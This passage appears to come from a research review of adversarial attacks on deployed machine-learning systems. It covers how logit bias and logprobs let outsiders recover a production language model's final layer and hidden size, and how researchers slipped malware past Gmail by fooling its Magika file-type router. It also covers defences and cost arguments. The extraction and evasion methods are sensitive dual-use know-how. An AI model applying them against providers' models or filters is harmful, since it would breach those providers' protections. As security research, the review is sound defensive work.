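A large enough bias brings any token into the top five. The attacker knows the bias and can subtract it, and the difference between two logprobs equals the difference between two logits, as in *ZOO*. One of the five places has to go to a fixed reference token, so each query reveals four new logits. For a vocabulary of 100,000, a full logit vector takes 25,000 queries. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) had already used a logit bias to infer hidden probabilities.

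The attack on Babbage needs at least 2,048 full vectors. With about 50,000 tokens, each vector takes 12,500 queries, so the total is about 26 million, consistent with the reported figure of under 40 million.

The attack needs more queries when each answer contains less information. If the API returns only the top token's logprob, the attack takes about one query per logit and is less precise. If the API returns no scores, the attacker can still search for the smallest bias that makes the model choose a given token. The best version of this search, which handles many tokens at once, took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the attack needs with five logprobs. Carlini and colleagues calculate that, under simplified assumptions, no method could use much fewer than half as many queries as this search.

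A parallel paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), adds a shortcut. In the five-token model, any two logits in the third list would have been enough to calculate the other three. Likewise, an attacker who has already collected $h$ full vectors needs only $h$ logits for each new one. With a hidden size of 4,096 and five logprobs per query, each new vector takes about 800 queries instead of 20,000 or more. Someone could also publish the first $h$ vectors so that others would not have to collect them.

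### The guess about GPT-3.5

Finlayson and colleagues, who had no agreement with OpenAI, published an estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs, and the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. The API complicated the work by returning one of several slightly different answers to the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware.

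They guessed that the true size was 4,096, because hidden sizes are often powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the count. About 500 such outputs would explain the gap between 4,096 and 4,650. But babbage-002's hidden size of 1,536 isn't a power of two, and neither are the sizes of two of the LLaMA models, so the evidence for 4,650 as an upper limit is stronger than the evidence for 4,096 as the true size. They also suggested that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, because open models of that width do. This estimate is weaker still, since models of the same width can have different numbers of layers.

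### How the providers responded

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected providers in December 2023, according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the blog post that accompanied their paper. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, eight days before the paper appeared. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so the attack didn't work on its models.

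OpenAI kept both features but separated them, so that a logit bias no longer affects the logprobs that the API returns. As a result, honest users also could no longer use a bias to see the probability of an answer outside the top few. The change makes the attack more expensive but not impossible, since the bias still affects which token the model outputs. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (June 2025) described OpenAI's API as still offering a logit bias and the top token's logprob, which together are enough to find any token's logprob by bisection.

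Access to scores has become rare. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, October 2025) reported that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave access to logprobs, and only for a handful of models. That may be slightly too strong, because other researchers have obtained logprobs from Google's Gemini 2.0.

A provider could also remove the logit bias or replace it with a list of forbidden tokens. Or it could disguise the hidden size by adding columns to $W$ and feeding them random noise too faint to change the replies noticeably. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide.

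Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a vulnerability and withheld publication until the providers had acted, but Finlayson and colleagues argued in their 2024 paper that providers could leave it open because it helps customers check what they are paying for. If a model's logits change but still lie in the same space, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes, the last layer has changed. The test can also expose a company that resells an open model under another name, unless the company has retrained the model slightly to avoid detection.

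### What else the scores reveal

Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer. In the five-token model, the hidden vectors would then lie on a circle, and $W$ would stretch the circle into an ellipse. An attacker who finds the exact shape of the ellipse can narrow the unknown matrix $G$ down to a rotation or reflection, which roughly halves the number of unknowns.

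Finding the ellipse takes far more queries and computation than finding the space. The number of logit vectors needed grows with the square of the hidden size. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting them would cost about \$1,000 for babbage-002 and \$150,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo, if its hidden size is 4,650. The computation grows with the sixth power of the hidden size, so doubling the hidden size multiplies it by 64. They recovered the ellipse of a model with a hidden size of 64, and a rough extrapolation suggests that a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years. They think this difficulty could be useful, because someone who knows the ellipse can easily check whether a set of logprobs came from the model, while an outsider would find it very hard to fake a set that passes.

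A single answer can also show how precisely a model stores its logits. Logprobs are the logits shifted by a common amount, and logits can take only the values that the number format allows. Suppose a format allowed only multiples of 0.5 and the API returned −0.3, −1.8 and −2.8. Adding 0.3 to each gives 0, −1.5 and −2.5, which are all multiples of 0.5. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, searched for such shifts and concluded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

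Researchers long thought the shift could not be recovered, because adding the same number to every logit changes no probability. The 2024 attacks therefore recovered $W$ only up to an unknown row that could be added to all its rows. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) used rounding to find the missing part. Computers store large numbers less finely than small ones. For example, a format might have steps of 1 below 32 and steps of 2 above it, and a user might add biases of 2 and 5 to the logits of two tokens. Logits of 30 and 28 become 32 and 33, and the 33 rounds to 32, so the tokens tie. Logits of 29 and 27, the same pair shifted down by 1, become 31 and 32, so the second token wins. If the server breaks ties in favour of the first token, the user can tell the two cases apart without seeing a score.

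Chen and Gong used this to recover the last layer of a very small model, with 512 tokens and a hidden size of 64, up to the unknown matrix $G$. They saw only the chosen tokens and needed about 14,300 of them for each of at least 96 prompts. They ran all their tests on open models and their own servers, where they could keep the logits stable between queries. The missing row also has no effect on the model's replies, so recovering it doesn't improve a copy's behavior. A server can close this channel by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before it adds the bias, because both pairs in the example then become 0 and −2.

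### Why the attack stops after one layer

Once the attacker has $WG$, they can compute the hidden vector $G^{-1}g$ for any prompt. They can't use these vectors to repeat the attack on the previous layer. The attack works on the last layer because that layer linearly maps a few thousand numbers to a much longer list. The hidden vectors come from non-linear layers, so they don't have to lie in a smaller linear space that would reveal the weights behind them. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* says that even one non-linear step is enough to block the attack.

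The layer-by-layer methods for ReLU networks don't help either. They rely on changing each input by a tiny amount, which is impossible with tokens, and they don't work on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens.

An attacker with only the last layer can't compute the hidden vector for a new prompt, so they can't run the model. They also can't use backpropagation to attack it, because that requires the weights of every earlier layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, but thought it might help with other attacks.

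The clearest gain for an attacker is cheaper access to full outputs, meaning the probabilities of all the tokens instead of the top few. Someone distilling the model could train a copy on them. Logprobs also help reconstruct a hidden prompt, such as the instructions a company places before each user's message. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* assumes an attacker who can get the logprobs of only as many tokens as the model's hidden size, because the rest add no information.

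## What have attacks on deployed systems shown?

Gmail checks attachments for malware in stages, one of which used to rely on Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. Anyone could download Magika's exact weights. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) used those weights to get a malicious file through Gmail. Most of them worked at Google, and they had the Gmail team's permission.

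### A router with public weights

Running every scanner on every attachment would be slow and expensive, so Gmail first looks for signatures, patterns known from earlier malware. If it finds none, it identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type, such as one for PDFs. Magika, one of the tools that identify the type, reads 1,536 bytes, a third each from the start, middle and end of the file, and returns a probability for each of 113 types. If Magika misidentifies a PDF as a Windows program, the file may never reach the PDF scanner, in which case the attacker doesn't have to fool that scanner.

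Magika's developers had never claimed that it could resist deliberate attacks, and had invited people to look for adversarial examples. Google had published the model with its weights. Nasr and colleagues sent several files through Gmail to check whether it ran the same version, and it behaved much as the public version did. This is weak evidence of identical weights, but Nasr and colleagues also state that the two versions had exactly the same parameters. An attacker could therefore compute true gradients for one part of the system, even though the other parts were secret.

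The researchers used greedy coordinate gradient search to choose which bytes to replace, and tested it on ten files of each type. When they could change any byte, five changes fooled Magika on 90% of the files. But such changes can break a file, because a PDF has to begin with certain bytes and many formats contain lengths or checksums that must stay correct. They then changed only bytes that a program ignores, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive. In seven common formats, 13 changed bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time, and with more changes the attack always succeeded.

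The number of bytes changed is useful for comparing defences, but it doesn't limit a real attacker. Nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment, so a malware author can change a thousand of them as long as the program still works.

### One file through the whole pipeline

The 90% figure describes Magika alone. Nasr and colleagues also report testing Gmail as a whole with one malicious PDF, and they had to do more than fool Magika to get it through. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, so that signatures wouldn't catch it. They removed the ".pdf" extension, because Gmail seemed to send files with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. They also altered the file so that older, rule-based tools would misidentify its type. Gmail then delivered it to another of their accounts.

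The file still opened as a PDF on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. On other systems, the victim might have to restore the missing ending first, and some would refuse. A single delivery proves that the attack can work but doesn't give a success rate for Gmail.

### A secret key in front of the network

The simplest response would have been to retrain Magika from a new random start and keep the new weights private. Against a model retrained this way, an attack that used one surrogate and changed ten bytes per file succeeded on only 35% of files. But an attack that used an ensemble of enough surrogates worked almost as well as one that used the real weights.

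Secretly shifting which parts of the file the network reads failed for the same reason. With up to 4,096 surrogates, the attack's success rate rose above 90%, and an attacker could narrow down the shift by sending probe files. Adversarial training instead reduced accuracy on ordinary files, from 99% to 97% when training against ten-byte changes and to below 90% when training against 15-byte changes.

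The defence that Google adopted scrambles the input with a secret key. It uses AES, a standard cipher that encrypts 16 bytes at a time in several rounds of substitution and mixing. The defence splits the 1,536-byte input into 96 blocks, puts each block through just one round, and passes the result to a network trained on scrambled files. A given block always produces the same output, so a familiar header still produces a pattern the network can recognise. Adding rounds would hide these patterns from the network too, and its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers tried it.

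An attacker can train surrogates in the same way but doesn't know the key, and a change that fools a network under one key may fail under another. Nasr and colleagues trained 512 surrogates with different keys and searched for changes that fooled them all. With 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded against the protected model only 20% of the time. Some of those successes may not have depended on the surrogates, because changing many bytes at random also causes mistakes.

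A key is closer than a set of weights to the kind of secret that Kerckhoffs' principle allows, but it is still not easy to replace, because the network has to learn the new scrambling. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the defence also fails against an attacker who obtains both the key and the weights, and that a large enough query budget could defeat it.

### What phishers do instead

Researchers carried out this attack on Gmail. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that criminals have little reason to do the same because simpler methods work. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already pointed out that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

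In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In slides about the work, Apruzzese (2023) reported finding no evidence of a real incident involving adversarial examples or gradients.

They then looked for attacks that nobody had reported. A security company gave them data from a commercial detector that compares screenshots of web pages with the sites that phishers often imitate. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples, and examined what had made each one hard to classify. Phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped it on 20 and left out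 the company's name on 16. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't rule out the use of gradients, because they can't tell from a page how its maker chose the changes. They also studied only pages that had left the detector uncertain, which would exclude any page that fooled it completely. PGD, a gradient attack, tends to make a model very confident in its wrong answer. The study is good evidence that phishers use simple tricks, but it could easily have missed successful gradient attacks.

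Their study of Facebook gives another reason why such attacks may be rare. A classifier that looks for nudity or hate speech is the last of four layers of defence. The earlier layers look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and behaviour unlike that of ordinary users. A blocked attacker doesn't learn which layer was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post. Query attacks like HopSkipJump depend on knowing how the model classified each input, so they would be hard to carry out here even with unlimited queries.

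### Few queries and many days

For their third case, Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a 2021 contest. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that each looked the same but got past seven detectors, which returned a score for every query. Four teams succeeded with every page on every detector, so they were ranked by how few queries they used. The winners used 320, and the other three used 343, 608 and 9,982.

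The third-placed team was one person, who finished on day 12. The winners were two researchers from the security company Kaspersky, who submitted their last entry on day 42. They had originally planned to copy the detectors with many queries, but changed their minds when they saw how few the leader was using. At the invented price of \$0.001 per query, they spent about \$10 less than the fourth-placed team, which had probably automated most of its work. A criminal would gladly have paid the \$10. (The winners' 42 days overstate their effort, since they spent part of that time waiting to see what others did.)

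Such costs get little attention in published research. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Tests used images in 63% of the papers, while only 5% covered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% included experiments on real systems, and 27% didn't mention economics.

They want threat models to cover every component of a system and to estimate the resources both sides need. The attacker needs time and expertise as well as queries and computing. The defender should weigh the likely damage against the cost of building and maintaining a defence. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that it costs more to build a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace than to compute an adversarial example.

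### What access do real systems give?

Whether an attack is worthwhile also depends on how much access the system gives. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry about one of their projects. In 32.8% of cases, outsiders could send inputs and see the outputs. In 25.1%, they had no access to the model, its outputs or any data, and in 7.4%, they could send inputs but not see the outputs.

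An outsider had the access needed for white-box evasion in 4.1% of cases, or 34.6% without the requirement to have the model itself. The table compares the number of queries these systems allowed with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries an outsider could send | Share of participants | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36.5% | – |
| fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
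| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| more than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| no answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and very few systems set a limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes attackers can do more than they can in practice. However, about a quarter of the participants allowed at least 1,000 queries, enough for many of the attacks in the table. A limit of 100 also protects less than it did in 2023, since DPAttack can now fool an undefended ResNet-50 on most photographs within that limit. Many industrial models use tabular data instead of images, and methods designed for images may not help attackers there.

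The survey also has limits. Its participants volunteered, mostly through social media and professional networks, and described their own systems. An internal tool counted as much as a service with millions of users. The figures exclude access by employees and clients, so they leave out attackers who are paying customers.

### When is a robust model worth its cost?

If attacks are rare, defending against them may cost more than it saves. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make this argument with a simple model. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy $A$ and every attack on it succeeds. A robust model loses $z$ of that accuracy, but makes no more mistakes on attacks than on ordinary inputs. If attacks make up a share $p$ of all inputs, and an error costs $c_a$ on an attack and $c_n$ on an ordinary input, then the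 robust model is worth having when

$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) > c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is what the robust model saves by stopping attacks, and the right side is the cost of its additional mistakes on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error cost the same, the condition reduces to $z < pA$. With an ordinary accuracy of 95% and one attack in every hundred inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy by more than those 0.95 percentage points, and the formula leaves out the cost of training.

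If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the robust model in this example can lose up to 8.7 percentage points of accuracy and still be worthwhile. But it can lose only about 0.1 points if just one input in 10,000 is an attack, even when a successful attack does that much harm.

Raff and colleagues judge that most companies face few attacks and can reduce the risk more cheaply in other ways. In one of their examples, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese government tax office's face recognition check and fraudulently obtained \$77 million. Registering people in person, or giving them a cryptographic key, would probably have helped more than a robust face recogniser.

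A weakness of the formula is that $p$ is fixed, whereas attackers will use a method more often once they find that it works, and will try new methods when old ones stop working. Raff and colleagues accept this, and expect attacks on models to become the easiest option eventually if companies improve only their other security. They recommend that banks, governments and companies that supply models to others consider robust models now. Gmail's case suggests that attacking the model can become the easiest option early for some systems, since misleading the router was easier than hiding malware from a specialised scanner.

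### Detectors that outsiders can't query

Gradient-based attacks may be least worrying for network intrusion detectors, which watch a network's traffic and alert its administrators. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2023, revised 2026) point out that an outsider sees neither scores nor labels.

Even an attacker with the weights would have trouble using a gradient. The detector's inputs are features calculated from packets, such as the length of the longest packet. A gradient might point towards raising that maximum while leaving the average length unchanged. But the attacker can change only the packets, and lengthening one to raise the maximum also raises the average unless they shorten another. The altered traffic must also still do its damage. Without access to the detector, an attacker can make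 random changes, with inconsistent results, or train a surrogate on similar traffic and hope the attack transfers.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) argue in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* that a simple model can make special defences unnecessary. They tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks with one to five hidden layers and between 12 and 123 input features. On average, attacks succeeded more often against deeper networks, and ReLU networks resisted attacks better than networks using two other activation functions. A shallow ReLU network with few features did better under attack than deeper networks with adversarial training.

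However, cutting the number of features from 123 to 12 lowered the one-hidden-layer network's recall (the share of each kind of traffic that it recognises) from almost 100% to 94.7%. The tests also used only attacks that follow gradients, so they can't rule out gradient masking.

elShehaby and Matrawy gave their attackers the weights on purpose, to make the test harder, while calling such access "highly unrealistic" in practice. That may be true of a detector that one organisation builds for itself. If the detector is a commercial product, an attacker may be able to buy a copy.

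### How outsiders get the weights

Attackers can get a model most easily when its owner publishes it, as happened with Magika. A company may have good reasons to publish a model, such as letting others check and improve it, but Gmail would have been harder to attack if it had run a version other than the published one.

Companies that don't share their own models may still build them from components that others can get. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of participants said they took a model from a third party and trained it further. An attacker who guesses which model a company started from can download it too. This doesn't give the attacker the final weights, but it does provide a surrogate with the right architecture. Matching the architecture was often the most important factor in the transfer experiments of Alecci and colleagues.

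Products that run on a customer's own device have to include the model. Raff and colleagues describe an attack on the antivirus program Cylance, which used a list of trusted features to avoid blocking harmless software. Researchers took the product apart and found the list. When they added strings from trusted programs to malware, it passed as harmless.

Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sun and coauthors, which found that 41% of the mobile apps that used machine learning didn't protect their models at all. That figure is five years old and may not describe current apps. In the wider 2023 survey, only 7.7% of participants said their model was publicly accessible, but that result covers many kinds of system and depends on what developers know about their own products. Encrypting a model inside an app gives only limited protection, because the phone has to decrypt the model to run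 it.

Weights and code can also leak. According to Raff and colleagues, a badly configured web server once exposed a face recognition company's code and training data. They regard robust models as a second line of defence after such failures. They still class white-box evasion as impractical against a typical company, partly because their definition requires the attacker to have a copy of the training data, whereas the attack on Gmail needed only the weights.

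Even a system that never releases its weights can reveal enough to build a surrogate. Proofpoint's spam filter added data about its decisions to the emails it processed. Researchers collected that data, trained a copy of the filter and used it for a transfer attack. Raff and colleagues note that other parts of the product still worked, so an email that got past this filter hadn't necessarily got past the whole system.

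### What the rest of the system changes

Most systems process an input before passing it to a model. This can destroy a small perturbation, as when an image filter accepts only whole-number pixel values, but it can also create new weaknesses. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack by Xiao and coauthors on systems that shrink pictures before classifying them. The attacker alters a picture so that it shows something different once shrunk. The model labels the shrunken version correctly, but the system is still wrong about the original, so a more robust model would not prevent the attack.

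Adding more classifiers usually helps the defender, but how much depends on their arrangement. Suppose three scanners each miss 10% of malicious files, and their mistakes are unrelated. If every file goes through all three, 0.1% of malicious files get past. If a router sends each file to one scanner, 10% get past, and more if an attacker can choose the scanner. In practice, scanners share some mistakes, as transfer attacks show, so more than 0.1% would get past all three. Simple rules can also hinder attackers. Gmail's rule about files ending in ".pdf" forced the researchers to remove the ending, which made their file less likely to work on a victim.

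Human reviewers can catch attacks that a model misses. The phishing detector sent uncertain pages to analysts, which should work well against label-only attacks because these often stop beside the decision boundary, where the model is uncertain. It would work less well against an attack that makes the model confident. People also notice things that models aren't built to detect. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed pattern that hides a person from face recognition when stuck to a hat, and note that a guard might become suspicious of anyone wearing one. A reviewer would be less likely to notice an altered comment inside a PDF.

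Retraining changes the target while the attacker is still working on it. The largest label-only extractions by Ito and colleagues would take years even at 1,000 queries a second, so they couldn't finish against a model that gets new weights every quarter. Evasion attacks take less time and are more likely to keep working after retraining. In experiments by elShehaby and Matrawy, regular retraining on new traffic made gradient attacks on intrusion detectors less effective. But when Magika was retrained on similar data, attacks built on one version still fooled another 35% of the time.

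A system that learns from its users gives attackers a way to influence its next version. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016, and users soon taught it to write racist messages. Raff and colleagues recommend that someone review new training data and each updated model before it goes into use.
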